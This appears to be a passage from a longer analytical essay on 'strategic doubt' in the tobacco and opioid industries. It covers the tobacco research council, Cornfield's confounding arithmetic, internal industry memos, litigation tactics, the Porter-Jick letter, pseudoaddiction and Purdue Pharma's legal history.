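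The advertisement was skilful because so much of it was defensible. The companies conceded that the doctors behind the mouse experiments were men of professional standing. They said that the results were not conclusive, which was true, and that authorities did not agree on the cause of lung cancer, which was also true in January 1954. But they added that the statistics against cigarettes could apply with equal force to many other aspects of modern life, and this was wrong even then. No other common habit was associated with anything like a tenfold difference in lung cancer.

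When the government sued, the companies' lawyers argued in Philip Morris USA's *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005) that the pledges had not been false when the companies made them. This is a reasonable test for a promise, since breaking one later does not show that it was a lie at the start. It works less well for the stated belief that cigarettes were harmless. In February 1953, eleven months before the advertisement, Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, surveyed the medical literature for his employer and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm the link between long, heavy smoking and lung cancer.

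### A research council that avoided the question

The companies founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee to carry out their promise, and Hill & Knowlton ran it at first. The companies renamed it the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964. Its associate scientific director, Robert Hockett, came from the sugar industry's research foundation, as *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* notes. Distinguished scientists sat on its advisory board, and most of the researchers it paid worked at universities. By 1986 the council had awarded more than $130 million in grants and had funded nearly 2,600 published papers.

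Both figures were accurate, and Abdalla and Abdalla accept that the money produced a good deal of sound research. But most of the money went to work that had nothing to do with the health effects of smoking. People inside the industry knew this. A 1958 Liggett & Myers document described the projects as not directly related to smoking and lung cancer. In 1963 Covington & Burling, a law firm that worked for the industry, observed that most of the research was "not designed to specifically test the anti-cigarette theory" (quoted in Tobacco Tactics).

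The council also paid for studies called special projects. Ordinary applications went to the scientific advisory board, but the companies' lawyers chose the special projects themselves, often to find and prepare scientists who could testify for the defence. Lawyers paid other researchers from special accounts outside the council. In *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program*, Bero, Barnes and colleagues (1995) examined leaked papers from Brown & Williamson and its parent, British American Tobacco. They found that scientific merit had played little part in the choice of these outside projects, although the industry told the public that independent scientists chose them.

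According to Abdalla and Abdalla, the people who awarded the grants rejected any proposal that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous or nicotine addictive. They sought research on other possible causes of lung cancer, including keeping birds as pets. In a 1990 Mississippi trial, the defence showed jurors a list of the universities and medical schools that had received grants.

None of this required anyone to falsify a result. A researcher with a grant to study air pollution and lung cancer could do excellent work and publish an honest finding. But when a funder pays for twenty studies of other causes and none of cigarettes, more papers appear on other causes, and a reader who counts papers will think the question is more open than it is. Philosophers have since built formal models of this effect. A university with an industry grant cannot see the pattern, because only the funder knows everything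 it has paid for.

### Fisher, Berkson and the honest objections

Some of the scientists who disputed the link raised objections that deserved an answer. The most eminent was Ronald Fisher, the British statistician who had developed the randomised experiment. From 1957 he argued that a person's genes might make them both like cigarettes and be prone to lung cancer. This became known as the constitutional hypothesis.

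Fisher had some data for it. In a German sample of twins, about a quarter of the identical pairs differed distinctly in their smoking habits, compared with about half of the fraternal pairs, who share fewer genes. So heredity apparently influenced smoking. He also seized on a finding in Doll and Hill's first study that the cancer patients had reported inhaling slightly less often than the other patients, the opposite of what one would expect if smoke caused the disease.

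Fisher was a paid adviser to the British tobacco manufacturers, but he had been interested in heredity for decades before they paid him. The hypothesis was not absurd either. Geneticists later found variants on chromosome 15 that raise both nicotine dependence and the risk of lung cancer, though each copy raises that risk by only about a third.

Joseph Berkson, a physician and statistician at the Mayo Clinic, worried about selection. People who agree to join a study, or who end up in a hospital, are not a random sample of the population. If sick smokers were more likely to volunteer than sick non-smokers, a survey would show more deaths among smokers even if smoking were harmless. Berkson also thought it suspicious that smokers died more often of so many unrelated diseases. He argued that a poison should have a more specific effect, and that such a broad excess suggested smokers and non-smokers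 had differed from the start.

Korteweg (1956), in *The Significance of Selection in Prospective Investigations*, took up a similar worry about selection in Amsterdam. He began by saying that nobody could ever prove mathematically that smoking caused lung cancer, a statement any tobacco company would have welcomed. But he said it would be enough for action to have strong indications that smoking was an important cause and a very low probability that something else was the main one. He added that every attempt to exculpate smoking had failed so far, and that an unknown factor became less likely the longer this went on. Korteweg's standard allowed doubt to shrink as evidence arrived, and Kehoe and his supporters never offered one like it for lead.

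### Cornfield's arithmetic

Jerome Cornfield, a statistician at the US National Institutes of Health, and five colleagues answered Fisher and Berkson in 1959. In *Smoking and Lung Cancer*, they calculated how strong the hidden factor would have to be to explain the link between smoking and the disease, without trying to find the factor or show that it didn't exist.

Suppose that smoking is harmless and that a hidden factor multiplies the risk of lung cancer by *R*. Let a share *s* of smokers carry the factor and a share *n* of non-smokers. The ratio of smokers' risk to non-smokers' risk is then

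(1 + *s*(*R* − 1)) / (1 + *n*(*R* − 1)).

If the factor is more common among smokers, this ratio is always smaller than *s*/*n*. (Cross-multiplying the two fractions cancels the terms containing *R* and leaves only the condition that *n* is less than *s*.) As in the emphysema example, the ratio also cannot exceed *R*. So if smokers have nine times the risk of non-smokers, a factor that explains the whole difference must be more than nine times as common among smokers and must by itself multiply the risk at least ninefold.

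The condition is very demanding because shares cannot exceed 100%. In the best case for Fisher, every smoker carries the gene. The table shows how many non-smokers could then carry it.

| The factor multiplies lung cancer risk by | Share of non-smokers who could carry it |
|---|---|
| 9 | 0% |
| 20 | 6.4% |
| 50 | 9.3% |
| 100 | 10.2% |
| Any amount, however large | Less than 11.1% |

If only half of smokers carried the gene, fewer than 5.6% of non-smokers could carry it for it to explain the difference in risk. Risk also rises with the number of cigarettes a day, so the gene would have to be more common in men who smoked two packs than in men who smoked one. Fisher's twin data showed that heredity has some influence on smoking, but not that nearly all smokers have a gene that nearly all non-smokers lack, or that such a gene is more common in heavier smokers.

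*The impossible confounder*, a recent paper on vaccines, gives a looser version of the rule, in which the factor's two ratios need only multiply to the observed one. A factor that was three times as common in smokers and tripled the risk would pass this test for a ninefold difference, but under the full formula it would produce a ratio of at most 1.8.

Cornfield and his colleagues also pointed out that smokers who quit had a lower risk than those who continued. Berkson had objected that smoking was linked to too many diseases. They replied that tobacco smoke contains many substances, so there was no reason to expect a single effect.

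Which argument persuaded people is open to dispute. According to *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, the decisive evidence against Fisher was the trend in deaths. Lung cancer had become common within a few decades, following the spread of cigarettes, and a population's genes cannot change that fast. The ideal test compares identical twins of whom only one smokes. Such a study came in 1996, far too late to affect the debate, and found more lung cancer in the smokers. *Causation, mediation and explanation* describes how epidemiologists have continued to examine Fisher's idea with modern genetic data, but as a problem in method.

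The arithmetic and the trends support each other. Better diagnosis might explain some of the rise in recorded lung cancer, but it cannot explain a ninefold difference between smokers and non-smokers diagnosed by the same doctors. After 1959, a critic who wanted to blame a confounder had to name one with these properties, and nobody did. In 1964, ten scientists appointed by the Surgeon General concluded that cigarettes caused lung cancer in men and outweighed all other factors. The tobacco industry had been allowed to veto candidates for the committee, so it had little basis for calling the committee biased.

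### Doubt as a product

The companies did not change their public position to match the evidence. In a July 1961 press release, the Tobacco Institute, their lobbying body, said that recent findings "weaken rather than support the claim" that smoking was a major contributor to lung cancer. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2006) listed the press release among the racketeering acts in the government's case.

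The companies' own scientists and lawyers were writing something else. In a 1962 passage reproduced in SourceWatch's *1962 Analysis of the Smoking and Health Problem*, Alan Rodgman, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, asked how a company that pleaded "not proven" could justify withholding its own data on smoke because publication might cost it money. In July 1963 Addison Yeaman, the general counsel of Brown & Williamson, considered how to respond to the coming Surgeon General's report. He wrote in the document, reproduced in Frontline's *Addison Yeaman Memo*, that "nicotine is addictive" and that the company was therefore in the business of selling an addictive drug. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

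The best-known sentence in the archive, "Doubt is our product", comes from a 1969 memo by an unnamed author, who called doubt the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind and "the means of establishing a controversy". Secondary accounts have credited the memo to various companies, but SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* identifies it as a Brown & Williamson document and offers only an educated guess about who wrote it. The memo was a marketing plan for putting defensive text into cigarette advertisements, so the author naturally called doubt a product and the facts about smoking a competitor.

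People quote the sentence without the passage that follows, where the author said that a controversy would give the company an opportunity to put across "the real facts about smoking and health". He may have believed that the real facts favoured cigarettes. If so, the memo is weaker evidence of lying than its fame suggests, but it is still evidence of strategic doubt, because he valued the controversy for its effect on customers and did not ask whether it was warranted. The Tobacco Institute was similarly interested in effects. According to the *Tobacco Industry Project List* (2015), the companies' chief executives approved a plan in 1967 for television spots on smoking and health, with opinion surveys before and after to measure the change.

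In May 1972 Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute wrote a less famous but more damaging memo to the institute's president, Horace Kornegay, reviewing nearly twenty years of strategy. He described the strategy as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". He proposed giving smokers something more positive to believe, either Fisher's constitutional hypothesis or the idea that illness had many causes, such as viruses, stress and air pollution. *Creating Doubt About the Health Charge*, by Landman, who worked for the American Lung Association, reprints the proposal. Fisher had put his hypothesis forward for scientists to test, but Panzer wanted to use it, thirteen years after Cornfield's reply, because millions of people "would be receptive to a new message".

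In the late 1970s, according to De Camargo, the companies shifted from disputing the science to defending the smoker's freedom, often through philosophers and citizens' groups whose links with the industry were not apparent. Some kept disputing the science for much longer. *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* reports that British American Tobacco told the US Congress in 2003 that the mechanism of causation had not been scientifically established. Hill had never thought a known mechanism necessary for a finding of cause.

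### Passive smoking and undisclosed sponsors

Doubt paid for by the industry was more plausible when researchers turned to passive smoking. Non-smokers married to smokers had a roughly 20% to 30% higher risk of lung cancer than other non-smokers. A modest difference in diet or income, or a few smokers who claimed to be non-smokers, could produce a gap that small. It was reasonable to be unsure in the early 1980s, when there were only a few small studies.

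In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero analyzed 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995 to learn why experts who reviewed the same studies disagreed. Two trained assessors, who knew neither the authors' names nor the hypothesis, scored the quality of each review. Barnes and Bero classed review authors as affiliated with the tobacco industry if they had taken its money or joined in activities it sponsored.

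| | Concluded that passive smoking is not harmful | Other reviews | Share finding no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors with industry ties | 29 | 2 | 94% |
| Authors without known ties | 10 | 65 | 13% |

They adjusted for each review's quality, topic and year, and for whether it was peer-reviewed. Affiliation was the only factor that predicted a finding of no harm, with an odds ratio of 88 (95% confidence interval 16 to 477). Before adjustment, the odds of finding no harm were 29 to 2 for affiliated authors and 10 to 65 for the others. Measured by probability instead of odds, affiliated authors were about seven times as likely to find no harm.

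The study's interval is very wide because only two affiliated reviews went the other way. Any authors with secret ties would have been counted as unaffiliated, making the true gap larger than the measured one. More importantly, the study cannot show that money changed anybody's mind, because the companies may have sought out people who already doubted the danger. That would reflect better on the individual authors, but the reviews would have misled readers just as badly. The ten sceptical reviews by authors with no known ties also show that a person could reach this conclusion independently. The industry multiplied a minority view until it made up more than a third of the reviews.

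The tobacco industry tried to conceal its part in this. *A Good Personal Scientific Relationship* describes Philip Morris's plan for regional teams of "independent" experts under a coordinating scientist and American lawyers. *A Systematic Review of Tobacco Industry Tactics in Southeast Asia* reports that the industry recruited consultants there and paid them through Covington & Burling. These consultants attended at least 34 conferences between 1988 and 1990, and officials who heard them speak had no reason to connect them with cigarettes.

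The industry also used this technique on questions other than health. *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans* describes two reports, from 1983 and 1986, that appeared under the name of the marketing professor J. J. Boddewyn. He did not mention his connection with the industry in either. In 1989 he acknowledged in a journal that he was "biased" because he had been a paid expert witness for tobacco companies. This information was just as relevant to the legislators who were reading his reports in 1983.

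### Exhausting the plaintiffs

Smokers and their families brought more than 800 claims against American cigarette makers between 1954 and 1994. About two dozen reached trial. The plaintiffs won two, and appeals courts overturned both verdicts. These cases failed partly because the claims had real weaknesses. It is hard to prove that smoking caused a particular person's illness, and many jurors thought smokers had made their own choice.

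Cost was the other reason. The companies contested every motion and questioned witnesses for days, and a dying smoker's lawyer usually got paid only after winning. In 1988 J. Michael Jordan, a lawyer for R.J. Reynolds, told colleagues that this aggressive approach made the cases "extremely burdensome and expensive for plaintiffs' lawyers", especially those who practised alone. Paraphrasing General Patton, he said that they had won by making the other side spend all its money. The family of Rose Cipollone, a New Jersey smoker who died in 1984, won one of the two verdicts. They dropped the case in 1992, after nine years of litigation that reached the Supreme Court, because their lawyers could no longer afford it.

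A vigorous defence by itself means little, since an innocent defendant may also fight hard. Jordan's letter is telling because he attributed the victories to the expense and did not mention the merits of the cases. The companies' supporters, for their part, called the lawsuits a deliberate campaign to inflict financial injury and stigmatise the industry, and some anti-smoking lawyers would not have disputed that.

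The industry's defence in later trials was also hard to reconcile with its earlier publicity. Robert Proctor, a Stanford historian, summed up the defence as "everyone knew but no one had proof" in Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007). By this argument, a man who started smoking in 1962 had only himself to blame, even though the industry was telling him at the time that the danger was unproven.

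### Lawyers and the hidden papers

Discovery threatened the companies more than any single verdict, because it could expose their research. They tried to block it with attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential exchanges in which a client seeks or receives legal advice. Guardino (2006), in *How challenges to tobacco industry attorney-client privilege claims*, explains that a company cannot make an ordinary document privileged just by sending it to a lawyer. The tobacco companies tried to do this on a large scale. They sent scientific reports to their lawyers or copied them into correspondence so that they could later claim the papers were legal advice. (Plaintiffs have made a comparable accusation against Meta.) In 1985 J. Kendrick Wells, a lawyer at Brown & Williamson, listed research papers to be removed from the company's files as "deadwood", and advised that nobody should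 make notes about it.

The secrecy failed when Merrell Williams, who worked for a law firm that represented Brown & Williamson, took copies of confidential documents, which reached Congress in 1994. Another set arrived at the office of Stanton Glantz, a tobacco researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, from a sender who signed as "Mr. Butts". *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (Glantz, Barnes and colleagues, 1995) described the documents, which showed how the companies had managed both their research and the risk of lawsuits. The company correctly objected that Williams had stolen the documents, but the theft did not make them false.

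Lawsuits then made the rest of the companies' documents public. In Minnesota, where the state and a health insurer had sued the manufacturers, the judge appointed a special master to review their privilege claims. Because privilege does not cover communications that further a crime or fraud, in 1998 the companies had to surrender some 39,000 documents they had tried to withhold. Later that year they settled with the attorneys general of 46 other states and agreed to publish millions more, as Smith and McDaniel (2016) note in *The Policy Dystopia Model*. The same settlement dissolved the Council for Tobacco Research and the Tobacco Institute, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*.

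### *United States v. Philip Morris*

The US Justice Department sued the companies in September 1999 under the racketeering law, which Congress had written to fight organised crime. According to the department, Judge Kessler sanctioned Philip Morris in 2004, before the trial began, for destroying evidence. The trial lasted about nine months, and 84 witnesses testified. Kessler issued an opinion of more than 1,600 pages on 17 August 2006.

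Kessler found that the companies had devised a scheme to defraud smokers in most of the areas the government alleged. She ruled that they had falsely denied that smoking caused disease while acknowledging the link in internal documents, and had lied about addiction, their control of nicotine levels and "light" cigarettes. She called the research committee a "sophisticated public relations vehicle". *In Tobacco Conspiracy, Lawyers Were Key* (2006) carries an extract in which she harshly criticises the lawyers for telling scientists what to study and what to leave alone, paying friendly witnesses while often hiding the connection, and sheltering behind baseless claims of privilege. *DOJ's RICO win against tobacco* (2009) quotes her finding that the improper claims covered many thousands of documents.

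The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reported that she cleared Liggett, a smaller company that had broken with the others in the 1990s and admitted that smoking causes disease. Philip Morris said that neither the law nor the evidence supported the ruling. An appeals court upheld nearly all of it in 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010.

The penalties were mild by comparison. The government had wanted $280 billion in past profits, but the appeals court had ruled this out in 2005. Kessler ordered the companies to stop calling cigarettes "light", to keep their documents open to the public and to publish corrections. The companies argued over the wording until 2017, when the first corrections appeared in newspapers.

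Companies went on demanding better evidence in other forums. When the British government consulted on plain packaging for cigarettes in 2012, four firms submitted 1,521 pages. *Representation and Misrepresentation of Scientific Evidence in Contemporary Tobacco Regulation* (Ulucanlar, Fooks and colleagues, 2014) reports that a full-time researcher needed 26 working days to analyse 105 pages from two of them. British American Tobacco had cited a survey in which none of the main reasons for giving up smoking involved packaging, but the survey had not offered packaging as an answer.

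### The markers from tobacco

The remaining four markers of strategic doubt come from the cigarette case. Private knowledge with public denial means that a company disputes a harm in public while accepting it in internal records. Steered funding is money directed to the questions, methods or researchers likely to help the funder. Hidden sponsorship is an undisclosed role in research, advocacy or testimony. Attrition and secrecy in court means litigating to exhaust opponents or keep documents from view. The first marker comes closest to proving strategic doubt, but outsiders can rarely see it during a dispute. The public could not read papers such as Teague's 1953 survey for about forty years, largely because the companies' lawyers kept them secret.

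## Opioid painkillers, 1980 to 2025

The makers of opioid painkillers, drugs related to morphine, mostly promoted weak evidence that their products were safe, whereas cigarette makers spent decades disputing strong evidence that theirs were harmful. The opioid makers could do this because medicine had little good evidence either way. Later, as addiction and deaths rose, Purdue Pharma, the best-known opioid maker, disputed how much its own drug had contributed to them.

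Purdue, owned by members of the Sackler family, began selling OxyContin, a slow-release form of the opioid oxycodone, in 1996. American doctors had mostly kept strong opioids for surgery, injuries and cancer because they feared addiction. Chronic pain from bad backs and arthritis was a far larger market, and to reach it the company had to persuade doctors that their fear was exaggerated. Gupta, Chernesky and colleagues (2024) report in *The opioid industry's use of scientific evidence to advance claims* that Americans' use of prescription opioids quadrupled between 1999 and 2011. Opioid overdose deaths rose from 4,030 in 1999 to 16,651 in 2010, according to Greene and Chambers's *Pseudoaddiction* (2015).

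### A letter of five sentences

Hershel Jick, a drug specialist at Boston University, kept a database of hospital patients and the medicines they received. In January 1980, he and Jane Porter, a graduate student, published a five-sentence letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine* based on those records. Of 39,946 patients, 11,882 had received at least one opioid. They found four reasonably well documented cases of addiction among patients with no history of it, or about one in 3,000, and concluded that addiction was rare in such patients.

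Porter and Jick's 1980 letter covered hospital patients, whose doses the staff controlled, and nobody followed the patients after they went home. It gave no doses or lengths of treatment, and did not explain how the staff would have recognised addiction. A case counted only if somebody had noticed it and written it down. The letter may well have been right about hospital wards, but it contained nothing about people who take opioids at home for years.

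In 2017 Pamela Leung and colleagues in Toronto studied how later authors had cited the 1980 letter "Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics". It had been cited 608 times by the end of March 2017, compared with a median of 11 for other letters from the same period. Yearly citations more than doubled in 1996, when OxyContin reached the market. About 72% of the citing authors used the letter as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 81% did not mention that the patients were in hospital. One wrote in 1998 that pain patients with no history of abuse were "literally at no risk for addiction". The Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale* reprints the letter and summarises the study.

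Even people who deplore this history get the letter wrong. CBS News, reporting on the Toronto analysis, described nearly 40,000 patients given powerful pain drugs, but that figure counts everyone in the database. *The opioid epidemic*, a review of how these drugs reach the brain, wrongly reports that the four patients became addicted after leaving hospital. Most authors who cited the letter were probably just as careless, and few had any reason to mislead.

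Purdue trained its sales representatives to tell doctors that fewer than 1% of patients became addicted, with Porter and Jick as a source. In 1998 the company drafted a letter for representatives to send to worried doctors, which Gupta and colleagues reproduce. It misdescribed how long Jick's patients had taken the drugs, which anyone at Purdue could have checked against Porter and Jick's five-sentence letter. Jick told the Associated Press in 2017 that he was "essentially mortified" by how the companies had used his letter. He had also testified for the government in a lawsuit over the marketing of pain drugs.

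Leung and colleagues thought the citations had contributed to the opioid crisis, but their count of what authors wrote cannot show whether any doctor prescribed differently as a result. In a *BMJ* editorial that year, Becker doubted that the letter alone had much effect on medical care.

Gupta and colleagues searched the court documents of opioid companies for 15 articles that supported five false or unproven claims, among them that no dose was too high. They found the articles in 3,666 documents, but this is not a count of deceptions because it includes court testimony and bare reference lists. One of the articles, published by Russell Portenoy and Kathleen Foley in 1986, described 38 patients who took opioids for long periods, two of whom had trouble with misuse. A sample that small is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 1% and 18%. Several of the 15 articles had authors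 who at some point advised the companies or took their grants, and readers often could not tell.

### Pseudoaddiction

In 1989 David Weissman and David Haddox published a report on a 17-year-old with leukaemia who was in hospital with pneumonia and severe chest pain. His doctors had prescribed small, widely spaced doses of morphine. After a few days he was asking for drugs by name and before they were due, and moaning and grimacing to get them, which staff commonly read as signs of addiction. Weissman and Haddox argued that he was simply in pain. They named his condition "pseudoaddiction", blamed it on the doctors, and recommended trusting the patient and giving him adequate relief.

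This reading of the case was humane and may have been correct. Problems arose when others applied it to people with chronic pain at home. Its supporters argued that someone who sought more drugs and reported unrelieved pain should usually count as undertreated. Some held that a failed drug test did not prove addiction. Under a 2003 scheme, patients who met three or more of the standard criteria for drug dependence were classed as pseudoaddicted if their behaviour was related to pain and addicted if it was not.

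As a test, supporters proposed prescribing more of the drug and seeing whether the behaviour stopped. But Greene and Chambers point out that an addicted person also stops seeking a drug, at least for a time, after getting it. The test therefore gives the same result whether or not the patient is addicted, and it exposes addicted patients to a higher dose. A patient's report of pain does not rule out addiction either, because the two can occur together and opioid withdrawal is itself painful.

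Greene and Chambers found 224 publications that mentioned pseudoaddiction, and none had tested whether it existed. Only 18 added any argument about it, and the other 206 accepted the term. Drug companies had supported 22 of the 224 publications or their authors, and Purdue was a sponsor of nine. Of the 18 that argued, 12 supported the idea and six questioned it or treated it as a social judgement. Four of the 18 had company funding, and all four supported the idea. Chance alone would produce that result about one time in six, so it is weak evidence of a funding effect, the tendency of sponsored studies to favour the sponsor, and is less telling than the absence of any test in 25 years.

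The original report on pseudoaddiction listed no company support, but its co-author Haddox later became an executive at Purdue. Another manufacturer, Endo, agreed to stop using the term in its New York marketing under a 2016 settlement with the state. One of its vice-presidents had testified that he knew of no research validating the term. By then the idea had spread well beyond the industry. In 2014 a network of clinicians who treat homeless people advised its members to rule out pseudoaddiction before diagnosing an opioid use disorder, citing the original report's case of a boy with leukaemia.

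Kehoe's definition of lead poisoning left out slight harm, but under the concept of pseudoaddiction, the most visible sign of harm from opioids became a reason to sell more of them.

### Payments to pain groups and advisers

Doctors and patients heard these claims from professional societies and charities as well as from sales representatives. In February 2018 Senator Claire McCaskill published an investigation which found that five opioid makers had paid nearly $9 million since 2012 to 14 groups concerned with pain, and about $1.6 million more to doctors connected with those groups. US law required the companies to report payments to doctors but not payments to the groups, so the public learned the total only because McCaskill demanded the records.

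The groups had issued guidelines and statements that played down addiction. Several of them opposed the 2016 advice from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to limit opioids for chronic pain. McCaskill's staff concluded that the money and the messages favorable to opioids were at the very least linked.

Purdue had given the most, over $4 million. In a statement carried by The Washington Times (2018), the company described its payments as annual dues and "unrestricted grants" to groups that wanted patients to receive appropriate care. Other makers told the Associated Press that they had set no conditions on the money (*Opioid Makers Gave $10M To Advocacy Groups Amid Epidemic*, 2018). That may be true, and AI companies could say the same of their payments to youth and mental health groups. But a company doesn't need to set conditions if it can choose people who already agree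 with it, as with the reviews of passive smoking.

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and publish the guide to evidence for judges, accepted about $19 million from members of the Sackler family, The New York Times reported in *Sacklers Gave Millions to Institution That Advises on Opioid Policy* (2023). Over the same years, the Academies were advising the government on pain and opioids.

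The National Academies' 2011 report on pain estimated that 100 million American adults had chronic pain. Burt Rosen, a Purdue lobbyist, had co-founded a forum that pressed Congress to commission such a report. One member of the committee that wrote it ran a bioethics centre that received $934,770 from Purdue that year. An official replied "No, sorry, can't do that" when a critic asked the Academies to disclose this.

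The National Academy of Medicine (2023) responded that the National Institutes of Health had paid for the whole report, that its committee had no conflicts of interest under the rules of the time, and that Sackler gifts had gone to prizes, lectures and scientific meetings, never to work on opioids. This is a good answer to the suspicion that the family bought the report, but it does less to justify not disclosing the committee member's funding.

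Two economists had derived the figure of 100 million Americans with chronic pain from a national survey, and an earlier international study had produced a similar proportion. But the figure covered chronic pain of any kind, and the CDC later estimated that 7% to 21% of Americans were affected, depending on severity. In 2012 Purdue's lawyers cited the figure as evidence of pain that was "untreated or under-treated". Two years later the head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, defended a strong new opioid by referring to 100 million people with severe chronic pain. Both applied a finding about one group of people to a different group, as had happened with Porter and Jick's letter.

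In 2016, a few months after a $10 million gift from the Sackler family, the National Academies began assembling a second committee, to advise the FDA on opioids. They removed four people before it started work because a senator had objected to their ties to opioid makers. The Academies stopped spending the Sackler money in 2019, and more than 75 of their members publicly demanded an explanation in 2023, according to Artdaily's *National Academies members demand answers about Sacklers donations*. In April 2024 the National Academy of Sciences asked a court for permission to remove the Sackler name from the funds and use them for other work, according to the National Academies' *NAS Seeks Court’s Relief to Rename and Repurpose Sackler Funds* (2024).

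### What Purdue knew, and whom it blamed

When the FDA approved OxyContin in 1995, it allowed a claim on the label that the tablet's slow absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug". Nobody had tested this belief. Midgley had given the same sort of assurance about lead in the streets, but this time a regulator had endorsed it. The FDA official who led the review later took a job at Purdue. The agency had the sentence removed in 2001.

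By then newspapers and prosecutors were reporting addiction and deaths, first in rural areas such as Appalachia and Maine. In February 2001 Richard Sackler, Purdue's president, wrote in an email that the company had to "hammer on the abusers in every way possible" and called them "the culprits and the problem". The email became public in 2019 through a lawsuit by Massachusetts. Purdue accused the state of picking a few messages out of millions.

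Sackler was partly right, since many of the people who died early on had misused the drug or had never been prescribed it. But people misused it partly because Purdue had sold so much of it by telling doctors it was unlikely to be abused. Blaming the abusers also left out patients who became addicted while taking it as prescribed.

In 2003, a team that included Haddox and other Purdue employees made a subtler argument, based on 919 deaths from drug abuse in which tests had found oxycodone. Oxycodone was the only drug that could have contributed in just 30 of them, or 3.3%. The figure was probably accurate, and the team did not hide where its members worked. Specific causation is hard to establish when people take several drugs, but oxycodone may still have contributed to the other 889 deaths, because one drug can make another more dangerous.

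A 2022 study by the economist Abby Alpert and colleagues gives better evidence on whether OxyContin and its marketing raised overdose deaths. Before the drug's launch in 1996, five states required doctors to fill in triplicate forms for strong opioids, and court papers suggest that Purdue marketed OxyContin less in those states. In the first years, sales there were less than half as high as elsewhere. The five states had previously had more overdose deaths than the rest of the country, but after 1996 their deaths rose much more slowly, and the difference lasted for over twenty years. The states differ in other ways, but any other explanation would have to account for the reversal soon after the drug's launch.

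Purdue's executives told Congress that they had first learned in 2000 that OxyContin was being widely abused. In a confidential 2006 memo, federal prosecutors concluded that the company had known of significant abuse within a few years of the drug's launch and had concealed it. They wanted to charge three executives with felonies, but their superiors in the Justice Department did not agree. The memo became public in 2018. No court tested its claims, so the evidence of private knowledge is weaker here than for cigarettes.

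### Two guilty pleas and a bankruptcy

In May 2007 Purdue Frederick, an affiliate of Purdue Pharma, pleaded guilty to felony misbranding of a drug with intent to defraud or mislead. It admitted that between late 1995 and mid-2001 some of its supervisors and employees had promoted OxyContin as less addictive and less prone to abuse than other painkillers. Three executives pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, which held them responsible as senior officers without requiring proof that they had known about the misbranding. Together, the company and the executives paid about $635 million.

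In November 2020 Purdue Pharma itself pleaded guilty to three felonies. It admitted telling the Drug Enforcement Administration that it had an effective programme to prevent the diversion of its drugs to illegal use, while marketing them to more than 100 prescribers whom it had good reason to suspect of diversion. It also admitted paying illegal kickbacks to prescribers and to a company that made medical records software. The penalties totalled more than $8 billion, but the government agreed to collect only a small part in cash because Purdue was bankrupt. The Sacklers paid a further $225 million to settle civil claims and denied wrongdoing. Prosecutors charged no member of the family in either case.

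Purdue filed for bankruptcy in September 2019, when it faced well over 2,000 lawsuits. Bankruptcy has an honest purpose, which is to divide limited money among creditors who would otherwise race to court. It also pauses lawsuits, and the judge extended that pause to suits against the Sacklers, who were not bankrupt. The family had taken more than $10 billion out of the company since 2008, about half of which went to taxes.

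The first plan would have shielded the Sacklers from future opioid suits in return for about $4.5 billion. A federal district judge overturned it in December 2021 because the family had not filed for bankruptcy themselves, as The Forward reported in *The Sacklers just lost their protection from opioid lawsuits*. An appeals court revived the plan, and in June 2024 the Supreme Court rejected the shield 5 to 4.

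A bankruptcy judge approved a new plan for Purdue in November 2025. The Sackler family and the company are to pay about $7.4 billion, most of it from the family over 15 years, and creditors who do not accept the deal keep the right to sue. The Partnership to End Addiction, in *Judge approves Purdue opioid settlement*, notes that the plan sets money aside for individual victims, which the other large opioid settlements did not, and that it does not prevent prosecutors from charging the Sacklers. The company must also publish more than 30 million documents, so more evidence of its internal conduct is likely to become public.

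### Missing evidence read as safety

Doctors who believed the reassurances had good reasons to want them to be true. A well-known 1973 study interviewed 37 hospital patients receiving opioids and found that nearly three-quarters were still in moderate or severe distress, largely because their doctors gave them too little medication and overestimated the risk of addiction. Greene and Chambers, who reject the concept of pseudoaddiction, agree that the rise in prescribing began with the recognition that doctors were undertreating pain.

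There was also no good evidence that opioids were ineffective for chronic pain. Drug trials usually lasted weeks, while patients might take the tablets for years. In 2014 a federal review found no study that compared opioids with another treatment or no treatment and measured pain, daily functioning or addiction after more than a year. Estimates of how many chronic pain patients became addicted ranged from 0 to 50%, depending on which patients researchers studied and how they defined addiction.

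The SPACE trial, led by Erin Krebs at the Minneapolis veterans' hospital and published in 2018, finally tested the benefit of opioids. Her team randomly assigned 240 patients with lasting, moderate to severe pain in the back, hip or knee to opioids or to other painkillers, starting with paracetamol and drugs like ibuprofen. Staff adjusted the treatment in both groups for a year.

| After 12 months | Opioids | Other painkillers |
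|---|---|---|
| Interference of pain with daily life (0 to 10, lower is better) | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Intensity of pain (0 to 10, lower is better) | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Side effects (0 to 19, lower is better) | 1.8 | 0.9 |

In the trial, opioids were no better than non-opioid drugs at restoring daily life, were slightly worse at relieving pain, and caused more side effects. The patients knew which drugs they were taking, but most people expect opioids to be stronger, so this should have favoured opioids if anything. Most of the patients were men, the trial excluded people already on long-term opioids, and it was too small and short to measure addiction. It does not show that opioids fail everyone with chronic pain. Patients whose doctors cut them off abruptly after 2016 suffered serious harm, which led the FDA to issue a warning in 2019.

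Still, the trial needed only 240 people and a year, and it came 22 years after OxyContin went on sale. It was also ethical, unlike a trial of cigarettes or lead. The gap in the science was real, but Purdue was partly responsible for it, because the company could have run a similar trial in the 1990s.

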